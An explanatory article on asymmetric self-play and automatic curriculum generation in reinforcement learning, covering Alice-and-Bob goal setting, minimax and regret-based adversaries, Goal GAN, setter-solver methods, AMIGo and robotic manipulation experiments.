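# Asymmetric self-play and automatic curricula: from Alice and Bob through POET and PAIRED to language models that set their own problems

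## What does it mean for one network to set tasks for another?

Asymmetric self-play is a way of training machine-learning systems in which one part of the system, the proposer, sets tasks and another part, the solver, learns by attempting them. Papers also call the two parts Alice and Bob, teacher and student, or adversary and protagonist. Each is usually a neural network. The solver learns from how its attempts turn out, and the proposer learns from some measure of how the solver fared. When the arrangement works, the tasks get harder at roughly the pace at which the solver improves. The result is an automatic curriculum, a sequence of tasks that an algorithm chooses during training in response to the solver's progress. Researchers have applied the idea to mazes, simulated robots and self-driving cars, and more recently to language models that write mathematical problems for themselves.

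The hard part is deciding what to reward the proposer for. The proposer can easily produce impossible tasks or ones the solver already does without fail, and the solver learns almost nothing from either.

### A maze with one reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards instead of from correct answers. The program that acts is the agent. Its policy is the rule, normally stored in a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into a probability for each action open to it. One run, from a starting position until the agent succeeds or time runs out, is an episode, and the total reward the agent collects in an episode is its return. Most work discounts later rewards, so that a reward arriving t steps into the episode counts for γᵗ of its face value, with γ a little below 1:

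return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained agents on mazes that make a convenient example. The grid measures 15 by 15 squares with a wall around the edge, which leaves 169 squares for a starting position, a goal and up to 50 blocks of wall. The agent sees only a 5-by-5 patch of the grid at a time. It gets no reward at all until it reaches the goal, and then it gets

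1 − 0.9 × M/T

where M is the step on which it arrived and T is the most steps an episode can last, here 250. Arriving after 10 steps is worth 0.964, arriving after 200 steps is worth 0.28, and never arriving is worth nothing.

A reward this rare is called sparse. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* that when rewards are sparse, only a small fraction of the agent's experience directly affects its policy. A beginner's policy is close to random. If reaching the goal takes ten correct choices in a row, each from three options, with no chance to correct a wrong one, a random policy succeeds about once in 59,000 attempts.

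What happens in the other attempts depends on the learning rule. A common family of rules, the policy-gradient methods, compares the return of each attempt with the return the agent has come to expect. Actions from attempts that beat the expectation become more probable, actions from attempts that fell short become less probable, and the size of the change grows with the difference. To keep the arithmetic simple, let success be worth 1 and failure 0, and let p be the solve rate, the fraction of attempts that succeed. The expected return is then p, so each success pushes the policy with strength 1 − p and each failure pushes it the other way with strength p. On a maze that the agent solves three times in ten, successes count for 0.7 and failures for 0.3, and the rule has something to work with. On a maze the agent never solves, every attempt returns the 0 that the agent expected, and the policy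 stays where it was. A maze it always solves has the same defect at the other end: every attempt returns the expected 1. (With the speed bonus in the formula above, the agent can still learn to take a shorter route, which is why such a maze teaches a little. Once it has found the shortest route, that ends too.)

The traditional remedy is to start with easy tasks and move on to hard ones. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) gave this practice its usual name in machine learning and showed that it can also help outside reinforcement learning. In one experiment, networks learned to sort small images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. Some trained first on only squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then switched to the full variety. They did best when they spent the first half of the 256 passes through the data on the easy shapes. A network trained on both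 sets mixed together did significantly worse, so seeing more pictures does not explain the gain. But Bengio and colleagues had to decide themselves which shapes were easy and when to switch, and they admitted that much more work was needed on how to make such choices.

An automatic curriculum gives those choices to an algorithm, which can track the solve rate. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write theorems for another copy of the model to prove. The method uses the solve rate bluntly, setting one part of the proposer's reward to zero if the solver never proves the theorem or if the theorem is among the easiest 30 per cent of its batch.

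### Playing against a copy, and setting tasks for one

The term self-play comes from games. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program is an early example, and AlphaZero (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017) is the best known. Given only the rules, AlphaZero started with random moves and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours.

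This is symmetric self-play, in which both sides play the same game and whatever one side wins the other loses. The symmetry spares the designer from having to find suitable opponents or invent a reward. Because the opponent is a copy of the learner, it is always about as strong, so wins and losses both stay frequent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes this as a natural curriculum of matched opponents. The reward comes from the rules of Go, which already determine who has won. Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that in two-player games of this sort where nothing is hidden, self-play can provably reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. This guarantee does not extend to games like poker, where the strategies can cycle.

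Asymmetric self-play gives up most of this. The proposer sets a task by placing walls, picking a destination or writing a theorem, and the solver attempts it. The rules of a maze determine whether the agent has reached the goal, but not whether the maze is a good one, so a designer has to write the proposer's reward from scratch. Nothing keeps the two sides evenly matched, either. Walling in a goal in a corner takes two blocks, which an untrained proposer can place, while a solver may need millions of steps to learn to find its way through a long maze.

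The purpose is usually different too. A Go program plays against itself to get better at Go. Sukhbaatar and colleagues wanted the practice tasks to teach an agent how its surroundings work, so that it would need fewer attempts at some other task later. *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Zhang et al., 2024) has a teacher propose difficult traffic scenarios that the teacher itself can drive through, because recordings of real traffic contain too few difficult ones.

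### Random levels and hostile levels

A level is one fully specified environment, such as a maze with its walls, start and goal all fixed. Two very simple methods supply levels without hand design, and most later work is a reaction to one or the other.

Domain randomisation draws levels at random, regardless of how the solver is doing. It has worked well, including in robotics, and takes very little computation. But random levels rarely contain structure such as long corridors and dead ends. With exactly 50 blocks, the grid that Dennis and colleagues used allows more than 10⁴⁷ different levels, and nearly all of them are open floors with scattered blocks. An agent can cross most of these by heading roughly towards the goal and stepping around whatever is in the way. The difficulty also stays the same throughout training, so the solver keeps practising the kind of level it has already mastered.

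The test results fit this account. Dennis and colleagues took agents trained on random levels and tested them, without further training, in mazes they had never seen. The agents did well when the new maze was also a random scatter of blocks. In two mazes that a person had designed to be difficult, they never reached the goal in fifty trials each.

The same paper uses invented numbers to illustrate a subtler problem with averages. One policy scores 75 on each of five levels, while another scores 100 on four and 0 on the fifth. Training on random levels favours the second policy because its average is 80, even though it completely fails a level that the first can handle.

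The other simple method is to train a proposer to make the solver do badly. A minimax adversary is a proposer whose reward is the solver's average return with the sign reversed. The idea comes from work on robust control, where engineers want a controller that still functions under the worst disturbance it may meet, and on its face it looks like a good way to find a solver's weak points. Three mazes show what goes wrong. In the first the goal is ten steps away, and the solver always walks straight to it. The second has a route of 50 steps, but the solver finds its way only once in ten attempts, and then after 200 steps of wandering. In the third, walls enclose the goal. Using the reward formula above and leaving out discounting:

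| Maze | Solve rate | Return when solved | Solver's average return | Minimax adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.964 | 0.964 | −0.964 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.028 | −0.028 |
| Impossible | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

The adversary gets its highest reward from the impossible maze, where the goal is sealed off and the solver learns nothing. The hard maze gives it almost as much at first. But if the solver practises on the hard maze and learns the 50-step route, the solver's return rises to 0.82 and the adversary's reward falls to −0.82. The more the solver learns from a maze, the more reward the adversary loses, while the impossible maze always gives it the maximum.

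This happened in the maze experiments of Dennis and colleagues, where solvers trained against a minimax adversary never progressed to longer routes than solvers trained on random levels. Of the two difficult test mazes, the adversary-trained solvers succeeded in 10 per cent of trials on one and in none on the other. Ten per cent of fifty trials is five successes, too few to conclude that the adversary's levels are better than random ones.

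A second experiment shows more clearly when training fails. The solver was a simulated one-legged hopping robot, and the adversary could twist its joints. For the first 300 rounds of training, the experimenters capped the adversary's strength, gradually raising the cap from a tenth of the robot's own strength to all of it. At full strength, the adversary could make hopping impossible, and the robot's reward dropped to zero and stayed there. So a minimax adversary can be usable if somebody limits what it can do. Zhang et al. note that adversarial methods for self-driving cars rely on such constraints to keep the scenarios solvable and realistic. But finding the right limit requires knowing in advance how much the solver can handle, which an automatic curriculum was supposed to make unnecessary.

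Researchers knew of a very similar trap long before anyone built these mazes. In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a system in which one network chose actions and earned reward whenever a second network failed to predict their consequences. As he recounts in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (2019), such a system could get stuck in front of a television showing white noise, which never becomes predictable. In 1991 he suggested rewarding improvement in the predictions instead of errors. His later *POWERPLAY* (2011) describes a program that searches for a new task together with a change to the solver. It accepts the pair only if the old solver fails at the task and the new one succeeds while still being able to do everything learned before. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration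 in Robots*, had robots set their own goals and prefer those where recent practice had improved their performance most. The robots learned faster than with random goals, and also learned which goals they could not reach. Sukhbaatar and colleagues considered this the closest earlier work to their own.

Designs differ in how they reward the proposer and in what they assume the solver can already do. Domain randomisation has no proposer to reward, and it relies on the solver succeeding at random levels often enough to start learning. A minimax adversary is rewarded only for the solver's failure, which makes sense only if every level it can build has a solution. Dennis and colleagues instead rewarded the proposer for the solver's regret, the gap between the best return achievable on a level and the return the solver gets. Three years earlier, Sukhbaatar and colleagues had dealt with impossible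 tasks more directly by requiring the proposer, Alice, to carry out each task before the solver, Bob, attempts it.

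## How does Alice set goals for Bob in asymmetric self-play?

In the scheme Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced, Alice and Bob are separately trained policies that take turns controlling one body. Suppose the body is a figure in a small maze with a light switch and a door. Alice moves first. She might turn on the light, open the door, walk to a corner and then choose a STOP action, which hands control to Bob. Bob's task depends on the kind of environment.

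In the reverse game, used in reversible environments, Bob starts where Alice stopped and has to return the environment to the state it was in when she started. In the repeat game, used in resettable environments, the simulator restores the starting state and Bob has to bring about the state that Alice reached. In both games, Bob's policy takes the current state and the goal state as inputs. The goal is a state that Alice has been in, so nobody has to describe it in words or coordinates.

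Bob also spends part of his training on a target task, the one the designers care about, such as reaching a flag. Alice plays no part in this task, and Bob receives zeros in place of a goal.

In the repeat game, Alice cannot set an impossible task because she has to complete it first. Bob has the same body, starting state and moves, so the actions she took would also work for him. She cannot wall in a goal as a minimax adversary can, because she would have to get through the wall herself. This guarantee weakens if the environment responds randomly to actions. In the reverse game, her actions prove only that the outward route exists. If she drops off a ledge too high to climb, Bob can never get back. The environment has to have a return route, which should be about as long as the outward one.

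### What the two rewards encourage

Let t_A be the number of steps Alice takes before she stops, and t_B the number Bob takes to finish. Their rewards are

R_B = −γt_B

R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

Here γ is a fixed scaling factor that keeps these rewards comparable in size with those of the target task. It is not the discount factor from the previous section. Alice and Bob share a limit of t_Max steps. If Bob fails, t_B is t_Max − t_A, the number of steps left after Alice's turn.

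With γ = 1 and t_Max = 80, the rewards come out like this:

| Outcome | Alice's steps | Bob's steps | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob fails a short task | 5 | 75 | 70 | −75 |
| Bob fails a longer task | 20 | 60 | 40 | −60 |
| Bob fails a very long task | 40 | 40 | 0 | −40 |
| Bob succeeds slowly | 20 | 35 | 15 | −35 |
| Bob is as fast as Alice | 20 | 20 | 0 | −20 |

When Bob fails, Alice earns 80 − 2t_A. Each extra step she takes lowers her reward by two points, one because it adds to her own time and one because it leaves Bob one step fewer. Her best choice is therefore the shortest task that he cannot do. Sukhbaatar and colleagues expect such a task to lie just beyond his current ability, where he can soon learn it. This assumption about the environment suits a long corridor, where going one step further is slightly harder, better than a task like balancing one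 block on another, which takes few steps but a lot of precision.

If Alice uses more than half of the steps, Bob has too few left to copy her. A task that takes her 50 steps, for example, leaves him only 30, so he may fail for lack of time. But Alice earns nothing from such a task, so she has no incentive to set it.

### The argument that Bob learns the fastest routes

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for these rewards. They argue that when Alice and Bob are in a Nash equilibrium, Bob's policy gets him from any state to any other in the fewest possible steps.

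The argument assumes a world with a finite number of states, where an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state. Policies are tables with a separate entry for each pair of current state and goal, so Bob can get better at one pair without getting worse at another. Starting states are random and cover the whole state space. The game is either the repeat game or the reverse game in a perfectly reversible world.

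Under these conditions, Alice earns nothing in equilibrium. She earns a reward only when Bob takes longer on a task than she did. But then Bob could earn more, because a route at least as short as hers exists, so the two would not be in equilibrium.

Now suppose that Bob is slower than he needs to be between some pair of states. If Alice ever sets that task, he could earn more by switching to the shortest route. If she never sets it, she could earn something by starting to: she would take the shortest route herself and beat him. But Alice earns nothing in equilibrium, so there can be no such pair. (The argument leaves out the time limit, under which Alice gains nothing from trips longer than half of t_Max.)

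This describes an equilibrium that training could reach, but doesn't show that training reaches it. Sukhbaatar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their learning rules, which change a policy in small steps, guarantee fast routes only for tasks that Alice sets with nonzero probability, and she may not set them all. Alice maximises her average reward, so she looks for the single task that rewards her most, although Bob would benefit from many different ones. There are no guarantees once neural networks replace the tables.

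### From a hallway to StarCraft

The simplest experiment used a hallway of 25 positions. Alice walked left or right and stopped, and Bob had to walk back to where she started. The target task, getting from one random position to another, was almost the same as Bob's. Bob learned much faster than an agent that practised only the target task with an ordinary policy-gradient method. He did about as well as an agent that received a bonus for visiting positions it had rarely seen.

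In a control run, Alice moved at random for all 30 steps instead of learning. This helped Bob at the very beginning but then held him back, because he never saw a long trip. Thirty random steps typically end only five or six positions from the start. The hallway experiment therefore gives some evidence that Alice's learning helps Bob, beyond the benefit of simply having goals set for him.

The maze with the light and the door is harder. While the light is off, the agent can see only the light switch. To reach the flag, it must turn on the light, flip a second switch that opens the door, and walk through. Agents that used self-play for a fifth of their training learned this far sooner than agents that trained only on the target task. In one run, Alice at first touched nothing, then set tasks involving one object, then two, then three, while a random Alice never set tasks involving more than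 one.

In the same maze, the success of self-play depended heavily on how closely it resembled the target task. When the light was off at the start of half the self-play episodes, the repeat game worked well. When it was off at the start of only 30 per cent, the repeat game did poorly and the reverse game did well. This is because Alice tends to turn the light off if it is usually on at the start. In the reverse game, Bob must undo her changes, so he practises turning the light on, which is also the first step of the target task.

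Two tasks used continuous control, where positions and forces vary smoothly. In Mountain Car, a car must rock back and forth to build enough speed to climb out of a valley. Rolling down is much easier than climbing up, which would have made the reverse game nearly useless, so self-play used the repeat game. It performed comparably to VIME and SimHash, two leading methods that reward an agent for exploring. In SwimmerGather, a simulated worm earns a point for each green apple it eats and loses one for each red bomb it touches. Neither apples nor bombs were present during self-play. With self-play, the agent earned rewards earlier than with either exploration method, but its final score was about the same as SimHash's. Without self-play, the basic policy-gradient method failed on both tasks.

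The last experiment used the strategy game StarCraft, with no enemies. The agent started with four workers and had 200 steps, a little over three minutes of play, to mine minerals, build a barracks and train as many marines as possible. Matching Alice's final state exactly would have been nearly impossible, so Bob succeeded if he had at least as many minerals and units of each type as she did. Self-play sped up learning considerably and in the end outperformed a method that rewarded the agent for reaching rarely seen states.

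Except in the hallway experiment, these comparisons count only target-task episodes. Sukhbaatar and colleagues leave out self-play because it uses no reward from the target task, much as researchers who train on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data often count only the labels. This flatters the method only slightly in Mountain Car and StarCraft, where self-play made up 1 per cent and 10 per cent of training. But in one version of the worm experiment it supplied 75 per cent of the steps, so the agent took four times as many steps as the comparison counts. The uncounted steps matter if a robot wears out or a simulator costs money to run.

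### Can Alice get stuck?

In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) tested asymmetric self-play on a task where a point had to reach a goal at the end of a G-shaped maze from anywhere in the maze. Alice started at the goal, moved away and stopped, and Bob had to return. At first this worked better than training from uniformly random starting points, but then progress stopped. They report that the method "fails to learn to reach the goal from more than 40% of start-states", which could mean either that Bob failed from more than 40 per cent of starting points or that he never succeeded from more than 40 per cent.

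They blame the way Alice chose her movements and the way she was rewarded. In continuous control, a policy commonly draws each action from a Gaussian distribution, which has a single peak, and an Alice with such a policy tends to settle on one direction. The reward becomes a problem if Bob improves faster than Alice, because he soon returns from every place she visits in less time than she took to get there (t_B < t_A). Her reward is then zero whatever she does, so she has nothing to learn from and keeps proposing tasks that Bob has mastered.

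To show this in isolation, Florensa and colleagues replaced Bob with a simple rule: he could return quickly from anywhere within a certain radius of the goal, but not from outside it. After ten rounds of training, Alice had settled on one small spot just beyond the radius, as her reward encouraged. When the experimenters then enlarged the radius, her spot lay well inside Bob's range and her reward fell to zero, but she stayed there. Making her movements more random might free her in this toy case, but Florensa and colleagues doubt that it would be enough against a real Bob, whose weak points become increasingly hard to find.

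Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied in a footnote that the analysis relies on a sudden jump in Bob's policy relative to Alice's, which is unlikely to happen in practice. (The footnote is directed at *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), a companion paper from the group behind the analysis, which refers readers to it.) This is a fair reply to the demonstration, in which the experimenters changed Bob's policy suddenly, but it doesn't explain why Alice also got stuck in the G-shaped maze, where Bob learned in the ordinary way. It also doesn't address Alice's tendency to favour a single direction, a problem on which the two groups largely agree. In the worm experiment, Sukhbaatar and colleagues saw that Alice mostly taught Bob to swim in her preferred direction. They suggested training several Alices and penalising them for behaving alike.

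### Robot arms and borrowed demonstrations

The largest test of the scheme in robotics came from OpenAI. In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021), Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues wanted to train one policy that could rearrange any objects on a table into any arrangement a person requested. Earlier experiments had used self-play to supplement training on a target task, but here Bob trained only on Alice's goals and was tested afterwards.

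Alice controls a simulated arm with a gripper for a fixed number of steps, 100 in the experiments with blocks. The goal is the arrangement she leaves the objects in. The simulator then resets the table, and Bob has to put every object within 4 centimetres and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of where Alice left it. An episode has up to five goals, and Alice starts each new one from the arrangement of the last. Once Bob fails a goal, his remaining turns in the episode also count as failures, but Alice continues setting goals. In a fifth of the games, one of the two plays against an older version of the other, which keeps training stable and prevents Bob from forgetting.

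The rewards no longer involve time. Bob gets 1 point for each object he puts in place, loses it if he knocks the object away again, and gets 5 more when everything is in place. Alice's reward for each goal is:

| Alice's goal | Bob fails | Bob succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 6 | 1 |
| Valid, but with an object outside the working area | 3 | −2 |
| Invalid (nothing moved, or something fell off the table) | 0, and the episode ends | 0, and the episode ends |

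Apart from the small bonus and the penalty, this is the minimax adversary's reward, restricted to goals that Alice can reach herself. It doesn't favour goals that are slightly too hard for Bob over goals that are far too hard. Yet when Plappert and colleagues tried a time-based reward like the original in the same system, performance was very similar.

A likely reason is that Bob could learn even from goals far beyond his ability. Whenever he fails, the system uses Alice's successful movements as a demonstration. It labels each of her steps with the goal she reached, then trains Bob to make her choices more probable. Plappert and colleagues call this Alice behavioural cloning. Behavioural cloning is the usual name for training a policy to copy recorded actions. The idea comes from *Learning Goal Embeddings via Self-Play for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a follow-up to the original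 work.

Copying Alice has its risks, since she may have reached the final arrangement by accident and by a clumsy route. The system therefore discards her demonstration whenever Bob succeeds without it. It also limits how hard one demonstration can pull. Bob minimises

L = L_RL + 0.5 × L_abc

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss and L_abc the loss for imitation. The second depends on the ratio between the probability that Bob now gives to Alice's action and the probability he gave it when the system collected the data. Once that ratio reaches 1.2, the loss stops rewarding any further increase.

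For the first tests, Plappert and colleagues designed four tasks with one or two blocks: pushing them into place, flipping them so that the right faces show, holding one in the air, and stacking. Bob learned all four without ever training on them. The comparison policies did train on them, a considerable advantage, and most also had a curriculum that the researchers had designed by hand:

| Training | Result on the four block tasks |
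|---|---|
| The tasks themselves, no curriculum | Learned nothing |
| Goals that start close and gradually move away | Learned to push and flip a single block |
| A gradually rising share of lifting and stacking | Learned nothing |
| Both curricula together | Never learned to lift or stack |
| Self-play with imitation | Learned all four |
| Self-play without imitation | Learned nothing |

In the table's last row, Alice's curriculum without imitation did worse than a hand-made one that simply moved the goals further away. The comparison policies had no demonstrations to copy, so the success of self-play here may come more from the demonstrations Alice automatically provides than from her skill in choosing goals. Keeping the imitation while having Alice act at random would separate the two, but the paper doesn't include that experiment. Removing other components one at a time had milder effects.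 Without the limit on imitation, Bob learned lifting and stacking a little more slowly, with some instability. Learning to flip became unstable when Bob copied Alice even after he had succeeded. Playing for one goal per episode instead of five made learning much slower.

Alice found goals that nobody had thought of, such as lifting several blocks at once and building a tower that she kept from falling with a joint of the arm. Bob eventually learned to do both. Plappert and colleagues also paired Alices and Bobs from different stages of training. In the games with two blocks, later Alices set harder goals for the same Bob, and later Bobs solved more of the same Alice's goals. This is the pattern an automatic curriculum should produce. Alice chose each component of her movement from 11 discrete values, so she did not have the single-peaked distribution that Florensa and colleagues blamed for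 Alice getting stuck in their experiments.

A larger version trained with up to ten objects of varied shapes and added camera images. It used 256 graphics processors for each policy, compared with one in the block experiments. The researchers then tested Bob on objects he had never seen, with 100 trials per task. He had to set a table, stand up dominoes, place chess pieces beside a board and assemble a tangram, and he managed many of these tasks reasonably well. He still had difficulty fitting wooden arches together into a rainbow, trapping rolling balls between cylinders and stacking more than three blocks in the right order.

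All of this had to take place in simulation, because Bob must start from exactly the state Alice started from. A simulator can restore that state at once, but on a real table somebody would have to put every object back.

### Later uses

Jansonnie, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation*, trained in simulation and then transferred the results to a physical arm. They kept OpenAI's basic rewards and imitation but simplified the problem to moving one cube, ignoring its orientation. Their Bob consisted of four basic movement patterns and a small network that blended them. After self-play, they froze the patterns and trained a new blending network for each new task.

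With a wall across the workspace, the retrained system succeeded in 98 per cent of simulated trials. Bob trained only by self-play never succeeded, but the comparison is unfair because he had not practised with the wall. When the task was to move the cube around a larger area, he succeeded in 94 per cent of trials and the retrained system in 83 per cent. The physical robot succeeded in 83 per cent of 103 trials in the larger area and in 59 per cent of 36 trials with a cardboard wall.

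Zhang et al. use a driving system to test how much it helps to require the teacher to act out a solution. The teacher controls some of the cars in a traffic scene. It is rewarded when the student's cars crash, penalized if there are crashes when it drives every car itself, and rewarded further for realistic traffic. The teacher could exploit this by driving aggressively towards the student's cars but politely towards its own when it drove every car, and so "solve" a scene in which the student had no chance. Zhang et al. closed this loophole by replaying the same aggressive manoeuvres in both versions of the scene.

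The full system had a collision rate of zero on ordinary highway scenes. When Zhang et al. removed the requirement that the teacher avoid crashes itself, the rate rose to 1.75 per cent, because the student became so overcautious that it swerved for no reason. But on a separate set of hand-designed emergencies, this student crashed in only 2.14 per cent of cases, compared with 8.78 per cent for the full system's student. Training with unsolvable scenes therefore made the student better at handling emergencies but worse at everyday driving.

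Their results are also relevant to the dispute about Alices that get stuck. The teacher's score stayed flat through training while the student kept improving, so a proposer that seems to make no progress may still be setting useful tasks. But the teacher's actual training signal was a smooth measure that also rewarded it for getting close to the student's cars, so its reward didn't become uniformly zero when the student learned to avoid the teacher.

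More recent work on robot hands mostly builds curricula without Alice. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes curricula that relax the physics or tighten the definition of success. One system starts with no gravity and high friction and gradually brings both to normal levels. Another shrinks the permitted error by a tenth at a time as the policy succeeds. *Play2Perfect* (2026) prepares a simulated hand for precise assembly through a phase of "play" that resembles Bob's training, in which the hand moves objects into one target pose after another. But each new pose is chosen at random near the last one, rather than set by Alice. Most such poses are probably reachable for a single object that fits in the hand, so there is less need for Alice to guarantee that they are.

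*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) applies the proposer and solver from OpenAI's version to language models, but its proposer writes a question instead of carrying out a task as Alice does. A written question comes with no demonstration and no proof that it has an answer. Robotics researchers had already run into this problem with networks that generate goals directly.

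## How can a teacher name a goal without reaching it first?

Alice can set only goals that she has reached herself, so she has to learn to act in the environment and take a turn for every goal. A simpler proposer is a network that outputs the goal directly, such as a pair of coordinates or a colour. This network doesn't have to act in the environment, but it may output a goal that can't be reached, such as coordinates inside a wall. The system also has to estimate how hard each new goal is from the solver's record on earlier ones.

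### Goals the solver reaches sometimes

Carlos Florensa, David Held and two colleagues based their estimate on the solve rate in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their solver receives a goal as part of its input, such as a position on the floor, and succeeds if it gets close enough in time. R(g) is its solve rate on a goal g. They define a goal of intermediate difficulty as one for which

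R_min ≤ R(g) ≤ R_max

and set the limits of this band at 0.1 and 0.9.

The limits matter less than they seem to, because the estimate for most goals comes from at most four attempts. The lowest solve rate above zero that four attempts can give is 0.25, and the highest below one is 0.75. In practice, a goal falls in the band if the solver has both succeeded and failed at it. When the true solve rate is p, four attempts include at least one of each with probability

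1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴

This probability is 0.875 when p is 0.5 but still 0.19 when p is 0.05, so nearly a fifth of the goals that the solver reaches only one time in twenty would pass as suitable.

These labels cover only goals that the solver has already tried. To produce new ones, the researchers adapted the generative adversarial network, or GAN, a design best known for producing realistic images, and called the result Goal GAN. A generator G turns random noise z into a goal, and a discriminator D gives each goal a score. With y = 1 for a goal in the band and y = 0 for any other, the discriminator minimises the average of

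y(D(g) − 1)² + (1 − y)(D(g) + 1)² + (D(G(z)) + 1)²

The discriminator learns to score suitable goals near 1, and both unsuitable goals and the generator's own goals near −1. The generator minimises D(G(z))², which pulls the scores of its goals up towards 0, and it can do this only by producing goals that the discriminator has trouble telling apart from suitable ones. The researchers added the middle term, for unsuitable goals, to the ordinary GAN objective so that the GAN could train on examples to avoid as well as examples to imitate. This helps when suitable goals are scarce.

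In each round, the solver practises on a mixture of new goals and older ones, which keep it from forgetting. The system then labels the goals and retrains both networks. At the start, a random generator would mostly name goals that an untrained solver never reaches, so the researchers first let the solver wander and trained the generator to imitate the places it visited. Like Alice's goals, these first goals are reachable because an agent has already reached them.

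The main tests used a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach any requested point, on open ground or in a U-shaped maze. It learned faster with Goal GAN than with random goals, goals set by Alice, or an adapted version of Baranes and Oudeyer's method. In a simpler maze with several routes, a moving point went from reaching 1 per cent of possible goals to reaching 98 per cent in 100 rounds.

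Only about 20 per cent of the goals were in the band at any time, but the robot learned almost as quickly as with a far more demanding procedure that tested random goals and kept only those in the band. It seems to be enough for some of the goals to be in the band. Choosing goals by the solver's recent improvement worked about as well, so these experiments don't show that the solve rate is the best measure of a useful goal.

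Goal GAN also assumes that practising some goals makes the solver succeed occasionally at nearby ones, and that the solver can eventually learn to reach any achievable goal every time. If chance limits even a perfect solver to a 60 per cent success rate on some goal, that goal stays in the band forever.

### Possible goals and goals possible now

A solve rate of zero can mean that the goal is impossible or that the solver isn't good enough yet. *Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions* (Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a goal's validity, which is whether any policy could reach it, from its feasibility, which is the probability that the current solver will.

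The proposer, called the setter, takes random noise z and a requested feasibility f, and outputs a goal S(z, f). A second network, the judge, predicts the solver's chance of reaching a given goal. The judge learns from the outcome of each attempt, so the solver doesn't have to repeat a goal several times to produce a label. The setter minimises the sum of three losses.

The validity loss is −log p(g), averaged over goals g that the solver has reached, where p(g) is the probability that the setter would propose g. Minimizing this loss makes the setter more likely to propose such goals. A goal counts even if the solver reached it while attempting a different one.

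The feasibility loss is the squared difference between the judge's prediction and the requested feasibility, both expressed as log-odds, log(f/(1 − f)). If the requested feasibility is 0.25 and the judge predicts 0.6, the log-odds are −1.10 and 0.41, so the loss is about 2.3. During training, the requested feasibility is sampled uniformly between 0 and 1, so the solver gets goals of all difficulties instead of only those in a band.

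The coverage loss, log p(S(z, f)), is high when the setter concentrates on a few goals, so minimising it spreads the goals out.

Racanière and colleagues tested the effect of removing each loss. In one environment, the solver moved around a furnished 3D room and had to bring a requested colour to the centre of its view. To get green, for example, it might have to carry a yellow object to a blue one and look between them. When the goal was a single colour, several combinations of fewer than three losses were enough. When the goal was two colours side by side, removing any one of the three made the solver substantially worse. In a grid world where the solver combined objects to make new ones, validity and coverage were necessary, but feasibility, the loss that matches goals to the solver's ability, only made the results more consistent. The researchers trained each version only three times,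 so small differences between versions are weak evidence.

The setter's behaviour helps explain these results. Without the coverage loss, it set less varied goals early on, and their range narrowed sharply later. With only the coverage loss, it spread its goals almost evenly over every goal it could express, most of which were impossible to reach.

Racanière and colleagues also built their own version of Goal GAN. It did as well as the setter on a simple location-finding task, but worse on a task involving colours, where it tended to choose goals that were too easy. They suggest that its discriminator spent too much of its training learning which colours were possible at all.

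Which goals are possible can also change from one episode to the next. When the researchers recoloured the room each episode, a setter that could see the room taught the solver better than one that couldn't, and both taught it better than random goals did. The setter did better still when they shrank its view to 4 by 4 pixels, which left little except the room's main colours. This worked because they already knew that those colours mattered. In harder versions of the grid world, with more objects and colours, even a setter that could see the grid didn't learn to produce feasible goals reliably.

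*TeachMyAgent* (Romac, Portelas and colleagues, 2021), an independent comparison, was less favourable to both methods. It used them to choose obstacle courses for simulated walkers and other bodies. Goal GAN ranked in the top three on three of five challenges when given a set of easy starting tasks. Without one, it beat random selection only where most tasks were trivial. It also did poorly when the researchers reset the solver during training, because the generator was slow to go back to easier tasks. On a harder set of courses, most of them impossible, the setter did no better than random selection, though Romac and colleagues had to write its losses themselves because the published code didn't include them. The best methods on those courses tracked the solver's progress and needed no definition of success.

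### A threshold that rises

In *Learning with AMIGo* (Adversarially Motivated Intrinsic Goals), Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2020) measure difficulty by the number of steps the student takes. They use MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with doors, keys, balls and chests, whose layouts change every episode. The teacher sees the starting grid and names one tile as the goal. The student reaches the goal by changing what is on that tile, for example by stepping onto it, opening a door there or picking up a key.

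Let t⁺ be the number of steps the student takes, with t⁺ = 0 if it never succeeds, and let t* be the current threshold. The teacher's reward is

+0.7 if t⁺ ≥ t*

−0.3 if t⁺ < t*

The student earns more for reaching goals quickly, so it works against the teacher by learning faster routes. The threshold t* rises by 1 when the student reaches ten goals in a row, taking more than t* steps each time. Later descriptions are looser. For example, *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (Mu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) says that it rises when the student "completes 10 goals in a row under the current difficulty threshold", which could be taken to mean ten quick successes instead of the slow ones the original rule requires.

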